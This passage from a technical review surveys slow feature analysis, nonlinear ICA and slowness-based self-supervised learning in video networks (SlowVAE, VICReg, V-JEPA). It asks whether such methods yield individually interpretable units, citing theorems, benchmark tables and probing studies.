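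The problem is worse in longer rooms. In a room ten times as long as it is wide, nine functions of x are slower than the slowest function of y. Franzius and colleagues used a track with these proportions, and the six slowest outputs were waves along its length with one to six half-waves.

A slow feature can also be hard to read on its own because it is a product of functions of different coordinates, and this can happen even when no two features are equally slow. In Franzius and colleagues' room, whose sides have a 3:2 ratio, the formula makes 9 of the 16 slowest functions depend on both coordinates. The share rises as more outputs are kept, reaching 21 of the first 32.

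A slowness objective can recover a cause without giving it a unit of its own. Giving each cause its own unit requires a further assumption, usually that the causes vary independently of each other.

### Independence, and why it isn't enough

Independent component analysis (ICA), the method that turned the rat's slow outputs into place-like units, began as a way of separating mixed signals. Suppose two people speak at once and two microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices. ICA looks for signals that are statistically independent, which means that knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. This is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. If the voices are independent and at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ICA recovers both, up to order and scale.

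The Gaussian exception arises because two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation.

In the square room, linear ICA can recover c and d from the mixed outputs u and w. When u is at its maximum, the camera is in a corner and w must be zero, but when u is near zero, w can take almost any value, so u and w are dependent. Among the rotations, c and d are the only independent pair, up to swaps and sign changes. But this works only if the researcher applies ICA to those two outputs alone. Franzius and colleagues applied it to 16, and 16 functions of two coordinates can't all be independent.

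A camera's pixels, however, are complicated nonlinear functions of its coordinates, not weighted sums of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that for general nonlinear mixtures, independence is far too weak a condition to identify the original variables. Take any two independent variables and stretch each one until both have the same Gaussian distribution. Their joint distribution is now circularly symmetric, so rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent, although each mixes both originals. The variables stay independent even if the angle of rotation depends on the distance from the centre. A flexible network could compute any of these pairs from the pixels. If it sees the frames in no particular order, no amount of data will show which pair is the right one.

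The order of the frames can help, because distorting a signal or mixing it with others usually changes how it varies over time. For example, a sine wave varies more slowly than its square. *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* (Blaschke, Zito and Wiskott, 2007) therefore proposed combining independence with slowness.

### Finding one slow source and removing its copies

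Sprekeler and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called xSFA. They assume that the sources are independent, that the function mixing them loses no information, and that the learner can compute any smooth function of the mixture. SFA can then compute from the mixture anything it could compute from the sources, so it finds the same outputs either way.

These outputs are products of "harmonics", each a function of a single source, like the waves in the two rooms. As a source increases, its slowest harmonic either always increases or always decreases, so different values of the source give different values of the harmonic. For Gaussian sources whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, the slowest harmonic is the source itself. The slowest output overall is therefore a copy of the slowest source, except that its sign may be flipped and its scale unevenly stretched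 or compressed.

The second source is harder to find, for the reason the long room illustrates. xSFA handles it in four steps:

1. Run SFA and keep the slowest output as the first source.
2. Compute many nonlinear functions of that source, such as its square and cube.
3. Subtract from the data everything that correlates with these functions.
4. Run linear SFA on what is left, and repeat with functions of all the sources found so far.

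In the 3:1 room, xSFA first finds the slowest wave along x. It then computes copies of that wave and subtracts them, which leaves the first wave along y as the slowest signal. xSFA doesn't help in the square room, because the first output may already be a mixture of the x and y waves.

Sprekeler and colleagues tested xSFA on pairs of sound recordings, which they mixed by wrapping one signal around a spiral and adding the other. The recordings came from two sets, one of 14 excerpts from Béla Bartók's string quartets and one of 20 excerpts of popular music, from classical to electronic. Given enough training data, xSFA recovered both recordings with a correlation above 0.9 in more than 90% of the pairs. Blaschke and colleagues' earlier method did so in about 70%, though on different data. xSFA's scores hardly changed when the mixture was linear or the signals were not mixed at all, as the theory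 predicts.

The failures also fit the theory. With longer training on the quartets, xSFA tended either to do very well or to fail completely. Sprekeler and colleagues attribute this to the pieces' similar long-term statistics, which amount to a near tie in slowness. In the popular music, the sources were too different. If one source has a Δ-value 20 times that of another, the Δ-values of the faster source and of the product of the two differ by only 5%, so SFA has trouble telling them apart. They estimate that resolving a 5% difference takes about 4,000 samples. They describe this as similar to what they observed, but the half second of sound that xSFA needed for good results on the quartets contains about 22,000 samples.

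Errors also accumulate, because the estimate of each later source depends on the estimates of the earlier ones. In a test with six artificial sources and 100,000 samples, xSFA recovered four with a correlation above 0.9.

The independence assumption holds for a camera wandering through an empty rectangular room. It fails in an L-shaped room, where some values of x rule out some values of y, so the slow features are no longer products of waves.

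### Learning from contrasts in time

Another group of methods uses time without requiring slowness. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments and train a network to identify which segment each data point comes from. The segment numbers serve as labels, so the data needs no manual annotation. The main assumption is that the segments differ statistically, since otherwise the network could not tell them apart. Each underlying source must be nonstationary, for example by varying widely in some segments and narrowly in others, and these changes must not run in parallel across sources.

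The guarantee follows from what an ideal classifier computes. For a data point x, the score for segment τ compared with segment 1 is, up to a constant,

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where p_τ is the probability density of the data in that segment. Each density contains a term for how the mixture stretches and squeezes space, which is the part that makes nonlinear ICA so hard. The term is the same in every segment, so it cancels. What remains is a weighted sum of simple functions q(sᵢ), one for each source sᵢ, with weights that change between segments. If the weights vary enough, the network's last hidden layer has to contain all these functions, up to a linear mixture that ordinary ICA can undo.

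The function q is typically a square or an absolute value, so for a camera whose range of movement changes from one minute to the next, a unit might give the camera's distance from the room's centre line but not which side it is on. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the side can in principle be recovered for a class of sources that includes Gaussian ones, but they acknowledge that the method in the proof may be very hard to implement.

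In tests on 20 artificial sources mixed by a network of up to five layers, estimates from time-contrastive learning correlated much better with the true q(sᵢ) than those from the other nonlinear methods tested, although accuracy fell as the mixing network got deeper. The method also learned features from magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine volunteers at rest. A simple classifier using these features could then tell whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting, more accurately than one using features from the comparison methods. This probe test can't show whether each unit matches one source, because nobody knows the true sources in a brain and the final ICA step, which is meant to give each source its own unit, makes no difference to such a classifier.

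Changing variances are common in brain recordings, natural video and financial data, according to Hyvärinen and Morioka, so the assumption isn't far-fetched. The segments are a weaker point. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) argues that dividing a recording by hand is expensive, inaccurate and often impossible, and instead adds a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring when a process switches between states.

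Sources whose statistics stay the same over time need a different contrastive task. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) introduced permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish short stretches of real data from stretches whose time points have been shuffled. If the sources are independent of each other, and each depends on its own past strongly enough and in a way that Gaussian signals don't, the method recovers each source up to a distortion of its scale. For Gaussian sources, it undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing and leaves a linear mixture, so a linear probe would recover the sources, but single units might not correspond to them.

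Later work generalized these results. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) replaces the time segment or the past with any extra observed variable that the sources depend on. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) proves that the sources can be recovered under a condition that covers those in the 2017 theorem and others.

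### Assuming that few things change at once

The most direct repair for the square room keeps a slowness objective and changes how it measures change. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, assume that changes are sparse. From one frame to the next, most causes barely move and an occasional one jumps. In their model, the probability that a cause z changes by a given amount between two frames is proportional to

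exp(−λ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|^α).

An exponent α of 2 gives a Gaussian, which corresponds to the squared changes in SFA. Smaller values give sparser changes.

Suppose the camera moves one unit along x and not at all along y. With α = 2, the penalty is 1² + 0² = 1. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same step has a magnitude of 0.71 along each axis, so the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The rotation doesn't change the penalty, which is why the square room has a tie. With α = 1, the penalty is 1 in the original coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones, so minimizing it favors the original ones.

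This depends on how the camera moves. If it always moved diagonally, the same penalty would select the rotated coordinates. If it is equally likely to move in any direction, as with the virtual rat, its steps are not biased towards any particular axes.

Klindt and colleagues prove that for any α below 2 the learner recovers the true causes up to order and sign, without the distortions of scale that the contrastive methods leave. The proof first shows that any alternative set of causes that fits the data equally well must preserve both the ordinary distance of each point from the origin and the α-distance between points. It then shows that only swaps and sign flips do this when α is below 2, whereas every rotation does when α = 2. The theorem requires strong assumptions. The causes must be independent and have Gaussian distributions, no two combinations of them may produce the same image,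 and the learner must assume the correct α and λ and match the data perfectly.

The central assumption was tested on more than 300,000 changes in the outlines of objects in YouTube clips and street video. The best-fitting α lay between 0.44 and 0.69 for horizontal position, vertical position and size, so these changes are much sparser than Gaussian ones. They are also too sparse for permutation-contrastive learning, whose theorem requires an α above 1 in this family.

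Klindt and colleagues' practical method, SlowVAE, is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Reconstruction discourages collapse. The training objective adds a penalty on changes between two frames, with α set to 1 for mathematical convenience. They score a network by matching each true cause with the unit that correlates with it best and averaging these correlations, so a score of 100 would mean one unit for each cause.

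The table compares SlowVAE with permutation-contrastive learning and with Ada-GVAE, a method by Locatello and colleagues for pairs of images that differ in only some causes. The last column gives results for a Gaussian version of SlowVAE, which resembles a probabilistic form of SFA, at the worst and best of six penalty strengths. dSprites contains simple white shapes with artificial sparse changes. Natural Sprites contains similar shapes that move and grow as objects in the YouTube clips did, and KITTI Masks contains silhouettes of real pedestrians.

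| Test images | Permutation-contrastive | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 45.0 to 52.0 |
| Natural Sprites | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 32.4 to 35.2 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.05 s apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 38.4 to 63.1 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.15 s apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 60.7 to 78.2 |

On the two sets of artificial shapes, the Gaussian version does much worse than SlowVAE, as the theorem predicts. On the pedestrians, the gap nearly closes at the best penalty strength, to 79.6 against 78.2. This comparison favors the Gaussian version, because its penalty strength was picked afterwards as the best of six, while SlowVAE used the same settings throughout. Even so, the pedestrian result is only weak evidence that sparse changes are what makes units readable on the most natural images in the comparison.

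No average comes close to 100, and on Natural Sprites SlowVAE has no advantage over the other two methods. The scoring accounts for part of the shortfall. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, but the labels count the two orientations as different, so no network could match the labels. Where the causes are easier to label, single units can be quite readable. In a SlowVAE that Klindt and colleagues show for the pedestrians, one unit correlates 0.95 with vertical position, another 0.81 with horizontal position and a third 0.95 with size. Each correlates at most 0.10 with the other two quantities.

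They also repeated the kind of simulation that Hyvärinen and Morioka had used for permutation-contrastive learning, with 20 artificial sources and sparse changes. With one mixing layer, permutation-contrastive learning and a relative of SlowVAE both reached correlations of almost 1. With five layers, permutation-contrastive learning reached 0.90 and the relative of SlowVAE reached 0.975. The older method thus did fairly well on sources that its theorem doesn't cover, so a method can still work when the assumptions behind its theorem don't hold.

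Someone who only wants to use the features may not need each one to be readable on its own. Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2020), in *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression*, compared SlowVAE's penalty with several others, including plain absolute and squared differences, by training a regression on the resulting features with few labels. The slow features did better than those of an autoencoder without a slowness term, but no penalty was best in every case. A regression can combine all the units, so it gains little from having each cause in its own unit.

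Natural video fits the assumption of sparse changes much better than the assumption of independence. When a pedestrian walks towards the camera, the silhouette grows and shifts at the same time. Klindt and colleagues tried to measure the harm from this dependence by shuffling the recorded changes so that position and size no longer changed together, and found no clear improvement. Their labels may be part of the problem, because they describe a flat silhouette while the person moves in three dimensions. A single unit that encodes the pedestrian's distance would account for both the growth and the shift. It would score poorly against labels for size and position, even though distance arguably describes the change better.

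## Slowness objectives in deep networks trained on video

SFA's eigenvalue solution doesn't extend to deep networks trained on ordinary video, because it combines a fixed list of functions, whereas a deep network also has to learn the functions themselves. Researchers therefore use gradient descent. They compute a loss on a small batch of frames, shift each of the network's millions of weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many thousands of times.

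The slowness part of the loss is simply the distance between the network's outputs for two frames that are close in time. Preventing collapse is harder, because SFA's constraints apply to the whole training set, while each training step uses only one batch.

### Pushing other frames apart

In 2009, Mobahi, Collobert and Weston trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on both labelled pictures and unlabelled video. According to Struckmeier and colleagues, training alternated between reducing the classification error on labelled images and reducing the absolute difference between the representations of two video frames. The method also pushed apart the representations of frames that were not neighbours in time, which prevented the network from producing the same output for every frame. The video steps improved performance on the supervised task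 and could make features invariant to pose, lighting or clutter.

Wang and Gupta (2015) pretrained networks without labels, using moving patches tracked through about 100,000 web videos. The loss required the representation of a patch to be closer, by a fixed margin, to that of the same patch later in its track than to that of an unrelated patch. After further training with labels, an ensemble of these networks scored 52% on a standard object-detection test, against 54.4% for an ensemble pretrained on labelled photographs. These scores are dated, and they don't measure interpretability, since a network can detect objects well without having any units that a person could name.

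Most later contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced with contrastive predictive coding in 2018. It turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(q, kᵢ)/τ) ]

For video, q can be the output for one frame and k⁺ the output for a frame close to it in time. The sum runs over the candidates, which are k⁺ and the outputs for the other frames in the batch. Sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. If the network collapses and gives every frame the same output, the loss is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, about 6.2 for 512, and any network that can pick out the right frame has a lower loss.

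In contrastive predictive coding, q is the network's prediction from a summary of the past. The further ahead the network predicts, the less information the past and the target share, and what they still share tends to change slowly. Van den Oord and colleagues make this connection to slow features. A drawback of all these losses is that they also push apart the representations of two frames that show the same cup in different videos.

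### Whitening inside the network

Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2019), in *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, stayed closer to SFA. They added a final layer that whitens each batch of outputs, so that the outputs approximately meet SFA's constraints before the slowness loss is applied. The layer finds the directions of greatest variance by power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix until the vector converges to the leading direction, then removes that direction and repeats the process to find the next one. Gradients can pass through these steps, so the network below learns to produce outputs that are slow after whitening.

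In one test of these constraints, they trained a linear model with six outputs on mixtures of cosine waves. With no constraints, all six outputs collapsed to a noisy constant. With only the unit variance constraint, the model extracted nearly the same slowest signal several times. With whitening, it extracted six different signals, about as slow as the exact SFA solutions.

Gradient descent also helped with stacked SFA, where early stages can discard signals that later ones need. Training all the stages together reduced the average Δ-value of five outputs from 0.0015 to 0.0003 in a network of three quadratic stages. In an ordinary network with three hidden layers, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.0009.

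Schüler and colleagues reproduced the virtual rat result in a modern architecture, the standard convolutional network MobileNet, using 250,000 frames and a narrower view of 90 degrees. When the simulated animal turned quickly, the 16 outputs encoded its position and hardly varied with heading. As in the original model, none was specific to one place until independent component analysis turned the outputs into sparse units. The researchers mapped all 16 outputs before and after that step, which gives direct evidence about individual units that is rare in this literature.

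The method doesn't scale well to many outputs. Each batch must contain at least as many frames as there are outputs, and the computation needed for the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of outputs.

### VICReg beside SFA

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, replaced hard constraints with penalties. The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance, and the three terms correspond closely to SFA's objective:

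| Purpose | SFA | VICReg |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paired outputs close (invariance) | minimise Σⱼ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩ | s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖² |
| Prevent a constant output (variance) | ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1 | v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)) |
| Prevent duplicate outputs (covariance) | ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for i ≠ j | c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j |

In the last column, n is the number of pairs in the batch and d the number of outputs. The vectors zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the outputs for the two members of pair i, zⱼ in the variance term is output j across the batch, C is the covariance matrix, and ε is a small constant. VICReg needs no counterpart to SFA's zero-mean condition, because variance and covariance both ignore the mean. The total loss is

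25 s + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)],

where Z and Z′ are the two halves of the batch.

If each pair consists of two adjacent frames, s is the sum of the Δ-values in discrete time. A constant output would make s zero, but the variance terms would add about 49.5 to the loss. Copying one unit-variance signal into every output would satisfy the variance terms, but each covariance term would be 8,191 with the 8,192 outputs that Bardes and colleagues used.

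The published network trained on pairs of random crops from the same photograph, with altered colours, rather than on adjacent video frames, so it learned to ignore cropping and recolouring. Bardes and colleagues also applied the loss to the output of extra layers, the "expander", which they discarded after training. People then use the 2,048 outputs below the expander, which can still be correlated even if the training goes perfectly. A linear classifier using all of these outputs together named 73.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.5% for a network trained with labels.

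Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, analysed VICReg's optimum using a graph that connects the members of each training pair, the same kind of graph that links SFA to Laplacian eigenmaps. If the variance and covariance terms are exactly zero, minimising the invariance term is the Laplacian eigenmap problem. VICReg on adjacent frames therefore has nearly the same optimal functions as SFA.

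With a slightly different variance penalty, Balestriero and LeCun could write down the best outputs explicitly. Take a pattern of values over the graph and let ℓ measure how roughly it varies along the connections (it is an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix). The optimum gives this pattern the variance

1 − (γ/α)ℓ,

where γ and α are the weights of the invariance and variance terms. Smooth patterns get nearly unit variance and rougher ones get less, until the roughest drop out. SFA gives every output the same variance, so in this respect VICReg is more like the predictive method of Creutzig and Sprekeler.

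The graph contains no information about what the frames show. If a film never repeats a frame, its graph is a chain, and the smoothest patterns on a chain are cosine waves in the frame number. A network that could compute any function would therefore learn these waves, which encode only a frame's position in the film. Real networks avoid this partly because they tend to give similar outputs to similar pictures, such as two views of the same kitchen filmed a week apart.

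For interpreting single units, the most important point in the analysis is that the coordinates such methods learn can be rotated arbitrarily without changing the loss, as Balestriero and LeCun point out. SFA avoids this by sorting its outputs by slowness, which helped make Berkes and Wiskott's units easy to describe, but gradient-trained slowness losses usually don't sort. Schüler and colleagues restored the order with a rotation after training. The same could be done to any whitened layer, but this is not standard practice.

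Halvagal and Zenke (2023) turned almost the same three terms into a learning rule for synapses. One part of the rule makes a neuron's activity change less over time, a Hebbian part maintains its variance, and a third part decorrelates neurons. Each layer learns from its own activity, with no error signal from the layers above. Linear classifiers could identify objects from the deeper layers, but the representation collapsed without the Hebbian part. The model also reproduced the way monkeys' neurons lost their object preferences in Li and DiCarlo's swapping experiment. This comparison with recorded neurons concerns only which of two objects a unit prefers, and a unit can prefer a boat to a cup without specifically representing boats.

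### Steady features

A network can also learn to keep the changes in its representation regular. If vₜ is again the step that the representation takes between two frames, a steadiness objective penalises the size of vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. Jayaraman and Grauman proposed this penalty in *Slow and steady feature analysis* (2015), arguing that slowness alone only teaches a network to ignore small jitters. When a camera pans across a room, each frame differs from the last in much the same way, so steady features should change in much the same way at each step. The method trains on triplets of frames, and Jayaraman and Grauman report that combining steadiness with slowness works best.

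Steadiness is close to the straightness that Hénaff and colleagues later proposed, but steadiness also penalises changes of speed along a straight path. It doesn't break the tie in the square room. If the penalty uses squared distances, rotating the outputs doesn't change its value, as with slowness.

### Video from head-mounted cameras

What a person sees over time is the natural training material for a slowness objective, and head-mounted cameras approximate it. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used recordings from three young children to train a network to identify which stretch of video a frame came from, much as in time-contrastive learning. The main test was whether a linear classifier could then name everyday objects. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) discuss that work in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* and describe the benefit of slowness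 for object learning as slight.

Their own study is much larger, using 64 million frames from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people. They predicted where each wearer was looking and cut out a square around that point, because people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. They then used InfoNCE to train two standard architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on pairs of frames up to a set number of seconds apart. When the limit was zero, both images in a pair came from the same frame and differed only in artificial changes, such as changes in colour.

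The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on the trained networks, in percent, for the same crop size and different time windows:

| Test | ResNet-50, 0 s | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | ViT-B/16, 0 s | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories (5 tests) | 46.0 | 47.6 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 46.3 |
| Fine distinctions, such as car models (5 tests) | 34.9 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
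| The same object in new views or settings (3 tests) | 57.9 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.2 |
| Type of scene (1 test) | 40.3 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 41.5 |

Slowness helped most with recognising a particular object from a new angle or against a new background, as the theory predicts for frames a few seconds apart. It did little for naming categories, and made the transformer slightly worse at it. Differences of less than a point probably mean little, because when Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three smaller subsets of the video, the scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.8 points.

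Using the camera wearers' gaze also helped. For ResNet-50, cropping around the predicted gaze instead of the centre of the frame raised accuracy at recognising particular objects from 62.8% to 67.0%. It rose further when both frames of a pair had to come from the same fixation, a period when the eye rests on one spot. This fits the idea that slowness teaches a network about an object only while the object stays in view.

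When the gaze does move on, the next thing in view is often another object in the same setting. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested whether the networks also learn these associations by comparing how similarly a network represents different objects with how often those objects appear together in photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match in the transformer rose from 0.41 without slowness to 0.48 with it. In ResNet-50 the gain was about 0.005. So a slowness objective may bring "pizza" and "refrigerator" closer together, which would help in guessing the context but make it less likely that a unit stands for just one kind of object. The study's scores all describe whole layers, so they can't be used to tell whether any individual unit stands for one kind of object.

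### Predicting representations

Meta's V-JEPA models, named for their joint-embedding predictive architecture, learn by a related method. The network sees a video with some regions hidden and predicts its own internal representation of those regions instead of their pixels. V-JEPA uses no contrastive examples, and its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network through which no gradient flows. Bardes and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody fully understood why such tricks prevent collapse.

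V-JEPA is mainly evidence about predictability, and about slowness only to the extent that the two coincide. Its objective would be a slowness objective if the predictor simply copied its input and the hidden region was the next frame. But a real predictor can also extrapolate, so the code for a rolling ball's position may change quickly, provided the change is easy to predict.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) scaled the method up to more than a million hours of internet video. A classifier on top of the frozen network reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test with 174 kinds of hand movement, such as pushing something from left to right. The researchers also used a decoder to turn internal representations back into pictures. In one case, a version of the model that takes a robot's actions into account predicted that a cup would move with the gripper if it was closed and stay put if it was open, although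 it placed the moving cup slightly too low by the last frame. Such pictures show what a decoder can recover from the whole representation, but not how the representation is divided among units. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that JEPA models are hard to interpret by design, because they have no pixel decoder of their own.

The theory for this family is now quite precise. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study LeJEPA, a variant that keeps paired outputs close and prevents collapse by pushing the outputs towards independent Gaussian distributions. They assume that the hidden causes are themselves independent and Gaussian, and that each changes between two views as

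z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. Any undistorted copy of z then has correlation ρ between the two views. A quadratic function has at most ρ², and a cubic one that is uncorrelated with the simpler functions has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Every nonlinear distortion therefore makes the paired outputs less alike, so the best network has to return the causes themselves, up to a rotation or reflection. They also proved that, within a broader class of worlds with independent causes and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the guarantee holds.

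Linear probes can undo the rotation and recover the causes, but a single unit may mix several of them. The theorem gives every cause the same ρ, so all of them are equally slow. This is the same tie as in the square room, but with as many dimensions as there are causes. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also prove that an agent can plan equally well in the rotated coordinates if its costs don't depend on the rotation, so in that case planning would not favor readable units.

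If the causes changed at different speeds, the tie would break, but the copies from the long room would return. Suppose one cause has ρ = 0.99 and another has ρ = 0.9. The square of the first, once centred, has a correlation of 0.98 between views, so a network with two outputs and only a whitening constraint would do better to encode the first cause and its square than to encode both causes. LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement rules this out, because uncorrelated outputs that are jointly Gaussian must be independent, and a variable and its square are not.

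Knowing what an agent did between two frames can remove the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA model can recover each cause separately when its predictions take account of actions in a suitable way, and describes this as the first such result for JEPA. Intuitively, if different actions change the behaviour of different causes, the causes are no longer interchangeable. Actions provide information that slowness alone doesn't, as segment labels do in time-contrastive learning.

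### Looking inside

Most of what researchers know about the inside of large video networks comes from networks trained to predict hidden regions of video, either as internal representations (V-JEPA 2) or as pixels (VideoMAE), and not for slowness as such. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same head-camera frames with time windows of zero and three seconds, but no one seems to have checked whether the three-second version has more units that respond to something a person can name.

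Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2. They trained probes on every layer to distinguish possible from impossible events, such as an object vanishing. In all four networks, accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through the layers. In V-JEPA 2 it rose from near 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%. In simulated videos of a single rolling ball, the ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion became readable only at the same one-third point.

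At that depth, most individual units in the layers examined responded most strongly to one direction of motion and less the further the motion deviated from it. Together, their preferred directions covered the full circle. Direction-selective neurons in the primate brain form a similar code. Many of the units were readable in the sense that a person could reasonably label one "moving up and to the left".

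However, the labels did not give Joseph and colleagues control over the motion. When they pushed the activations along a single probe's direction, the decoded motion hardly changed and missed the target by more than 80 degrees. They had to adjust dozens of independent directions in the activations together to bring the error below half a degree. Information about the ball's direction of motion was spread over 40 to 50 such directions, and over as many as 80 nearer the output. They measured success by the decoded motion, so their results do not show whether the network's own predictions would also have changed.

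The code for motion direction also overlapped very little with the code that distinguished possible from impossible events, so the network does not seem to reuse a single set of physical variables. Both codes did rely on parts of the network at the one-third point that combine information only from neighbouring patches and frames. Suppressing this local processing reduced the variance in the ball's direction that a probe could explain from 97% to 14%, and accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 62%. Accuracy on still photographs stayed at about 33%.

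The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in pixels, shows a similar transition, so V-JEPA's objective alone can't explain the one-third point. The smaller VideoMAE-v2 networks didn't show the transition reliably, which could be due to their size, data or objective. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this work by intervening on the activations of a trained VideoMAE.

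Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find interpretable features when single units respond to a mixture of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation using a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) presents the first systematic study of them on video. The study applied them to VideoMAE and to DINOv2, which was trained on still images. Each network's dictionary had 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active for any patch of a frame.

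Some features were easy to describe, such as one for flat surfaces and one for pushing something off a table. But they flickered. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in the third frame, absent in the fourth and back in the sixth. The autoencoder picks the 64 strongest features separately for each frame, so a tiny change in the picture can swap one for another. To correct this, Dokme and Vishwanath added an InfoNCE term that rewards similar features at the same position in consecutive frames. These are the results for DINOv2:

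| Representation | Variance explained | Correlation between successive frames | Actions named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| The same, smoothed over time afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| With the temporal term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With the temporal term and a two-level dictionary, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

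The standard autoencoder made the average feature faster, raising its Δ-value from 1.13 to 1.45 (white noise would have a value of 2). Smoothing the features afterwards barely helped and ruined classification. Learning slower features did not ruin classification, but it made the reconstruction of the original activations less faithful. For VideoMAE, the temporal term made little difference to classification, perhaps because training on video had already made its activations coherent.

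Slower features were not much easier to label with an action. Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated each feature most and counted how many showed the same action. For the top 50 features, the average was 1.4 with the standard autoencoder and 1.6 with the temporal term. A variant that mostly pairs neighbouring patches within a frame had the highest average, 1.7. A feature may represent an object or a surface instead, which this count would miss.

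They also found that a common automatic measure of readability, which scores a feature by how similar its top clips are to one another, is flawed because the scores depend on which network is used to measure similarity. Using each network's own activations gave VideoMAE's features a score of 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36, which made video training appear to produce far more readable features. Using a third network, CLIP, for both gave each a score of 0.68.

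## What changes with scale, supervision and input

The small-model results apply to large networks only if they survive a change in the network's size, its training signal and its input.

### Slow outputs that ignore the world

SFA's success in small models came partly from what those models could not compute. In the theoretical study from 2003, Wiskott removed this limit by dropping the input from the problem. What is the slowest signal y(t) that any system could produce over a recording of length D, if it only has to meet SFA's constraints? The best signals satisfy

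ÿ = −Δy

with zero slope at both ends of the recording, and the solutions are

yⱼ(t) = √2 cos(jπt/D), with Δⱼ = (jπ/D)² and j = 1, 2, 3, …

Wiskott calls these the optimal free responses, because no input constrains them. The first falls smoothly from its highest value at the start of the recording to its lowest at the end. It varies slightly more slowly than a straight ramp, with a Δ-value of 9.87/D² instead of 12/D².

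For a recording of 1,000 seconds, the first free response has a Δ-value of about 0.00001 per second squared. If the camera typically moves one room length in six seconds, the slowest function of its position has a Δ-value of about 0.27, and 166 free responses are slower. A network with 100 outputs and no limit on the functions it can learn would therefore encode the time since the recording began and nothing about the room.

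The free responses would be the same for a film of a kitchen and a film of a motorway, as would the waves that VICReg's graph predicts for films without repeated frames. To produce these responses from single frames, a network has to identify each frame and encode when it occurred. A large enough network can do this because real frames always differ in some detail, such as sensor noise. It would then satisfy the objective perfectly without representing the world, and its outputs on a new film would be meaningless.

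A very flexible network can memorise its training film when the film is too short for its pictures to recur. Flexibility alone doesn't cause this problem. Sprekeler and Wiskott's *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis* allows functions of any complexity but still requires the output to depend on the input, so the same picture must give the same output each time it appears. The optimal functions then solve the same kind of differential equation that produced the waves across the virtual rat's room.

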